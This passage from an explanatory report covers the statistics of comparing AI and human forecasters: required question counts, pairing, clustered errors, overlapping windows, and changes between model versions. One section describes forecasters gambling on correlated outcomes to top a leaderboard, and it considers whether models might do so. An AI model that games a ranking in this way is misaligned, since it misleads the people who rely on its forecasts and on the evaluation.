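
Even with 550 questions, an evaluator has only about a 50% chance of observing a difference of at least two standard errors when the true difference is 0.017, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 1,100 questions.

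The superforecasters' lead comes from only 57 questions. Dominus's 95% interval for it, −0.035 to −0.002, just excludes zero because the superforecasters and the market had similar penalties. The interval implies that the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.065, which means 58 questions are enough for the lead to reach two standard errors.

Pairing reduces the number of questions needed whenever forecasters make similar errors. Among the six models that Li and colleagues tested, the average correlation between two models' squared errors was 0.62 on the later questions. At that correlation, and with equal variances, a paired comparison has 38% of the variance of a comparison on separate sets of questions of the same size.

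Some published claims rest on far fewer questions than they need. *AI forecasting in 2026* reviews one based on Brier scores of 0.0934 for a language model and 0.0952 for a human crowd on 177 questions. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 49,000 questions if the standard deviation were 0.2, or about 5,200 if it were 0.065. Before recalibration, the model scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd.

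Tournament rankings have the same weakness. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, from a tournament in early 2026, the ten best bots averaged between 13.2 and 18.9 points, where higher is better. The confidence intervals for these averages were about 8.5 points wide, so the order within the top ten is mostly uncertain.

These calculations assume independent questions. If ten questions all depend on one court ruling, they provide little more evidence than one. When questions come in groups of m and the differences within a group have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent questions. With 550 questions in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 5.5, so the average is only as precise as one from 100 independent questions.

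An evaluator can allow for this by calculating a clustered standard error. Let dᵢ be the difference in penalty on question i and d̄ the average over all N questions. The evaluator adds up dᵢ − d̄ within each group, squares each group's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by N. Deviations with the same sign within a group add up before squaring, which raises the standard error. Hathidara gets a similar result by resampling whole tasks, because all steps of an attempt share one outcome. Prophet Arena's 1,367 events contain 72,136 yes-or-no markets, about 53 per event, and treating those as independent would make the results look far more precise than they are.

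Overlapping time windows create the same problem, but it is harder to notice. Suppose a benchmark asks every two weeks whether a share price will be higher in 90 days. Two successive questions overlap by 76 days. If daily price changes are independent and equally variable, the two 90-day changes have a correlation of 0.84. A year of such questions contains 26 forecasts but only about four separate 90-day periods. Clustering by company would account for the overlap, but not for a market crash that moves every share at once.

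### Topping a table with one bold bet

Forecasters also have a reason to gamble when outcomes depend on one another, as in the earlier example of questions that all depended on the 2024 presidential election. Honest forecasts get the best proper score on average, but a leaderboard ranks forecasters on a single set of outcomes, so a gamble can improve the chance of coming first. Paleka and colleagues cite the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer.

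This can happen without anyone intending it. If developers submit twenty models, and ten happen to lean strongly towards one party and ten towards the other, ten will rank near the top after the election. Anyone who then picks the best will overestimate its skill. There is little evidence that current models make such consistent bets, and Paleka and colleagues think they may be too inconsistent to do so. But picking the best of many entries exaggerates skill even without gambling. Dominus estimates that about 90 of the 527 systems tested on ForecastBench could really have been no better or worse than the market. About two of those would appear significantly better by chance alone, and two systems did. Others had singled out both before the analysis, so luck is a less likely explanation for their results.

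Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. Suppose one even-odds event decides every question in each period, and a gambler scores 0 for a win and 1 for a loss. To average below 0.20 over four periods, the gambler has to win all four bets. The chance of that is one in 16, compared with one in two for a single period. The forecast dates must differ as well as the settlement dates, because forecasts made before an election about each of the next four years could all depend on its result.

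### Results for models that developers have replaced

By the time a three-year forecast settles, few people may still use the model that made it. The result is still a fair test of that version at that lead time, and it matters to anyone who acted on the forecast, but it is much weaker evidence about the current model. A newer model may even score worse, as the newer of the two Opus models did on the same questions.

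An evaluator can compare two versions of a model by running both on the same short-term questions before the old one is withdrawn. Suppose the old version was 10 points overconfident at one month and 15 points at three years, and the new version is 2 points overconfident at one month. If the extra 5 points come from the longer wait rather than the model, the new version would be about 7 points overconfident at three years. Only the new version's own three-year outcomes can test that assumption. Li and colleagues list the exact versions they used because developers eventually withdraw them, after which nobody outside the developer can repeat the comparison. Open models avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy.

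Extrapolating a trend across model versions is no substitute for measured results. Kučinskas and colleagues fitted straight lines to ForecastBench results to project when AI systems would match superforecasters. The same forecasts gave a date of March 2027 using Brier scores and May 2027 using the Brier Index. The Forecasting Research Institute then reported likely parity in July 2026, which was earlier than both central estimates but within both 95% intervals, each about two years wide.
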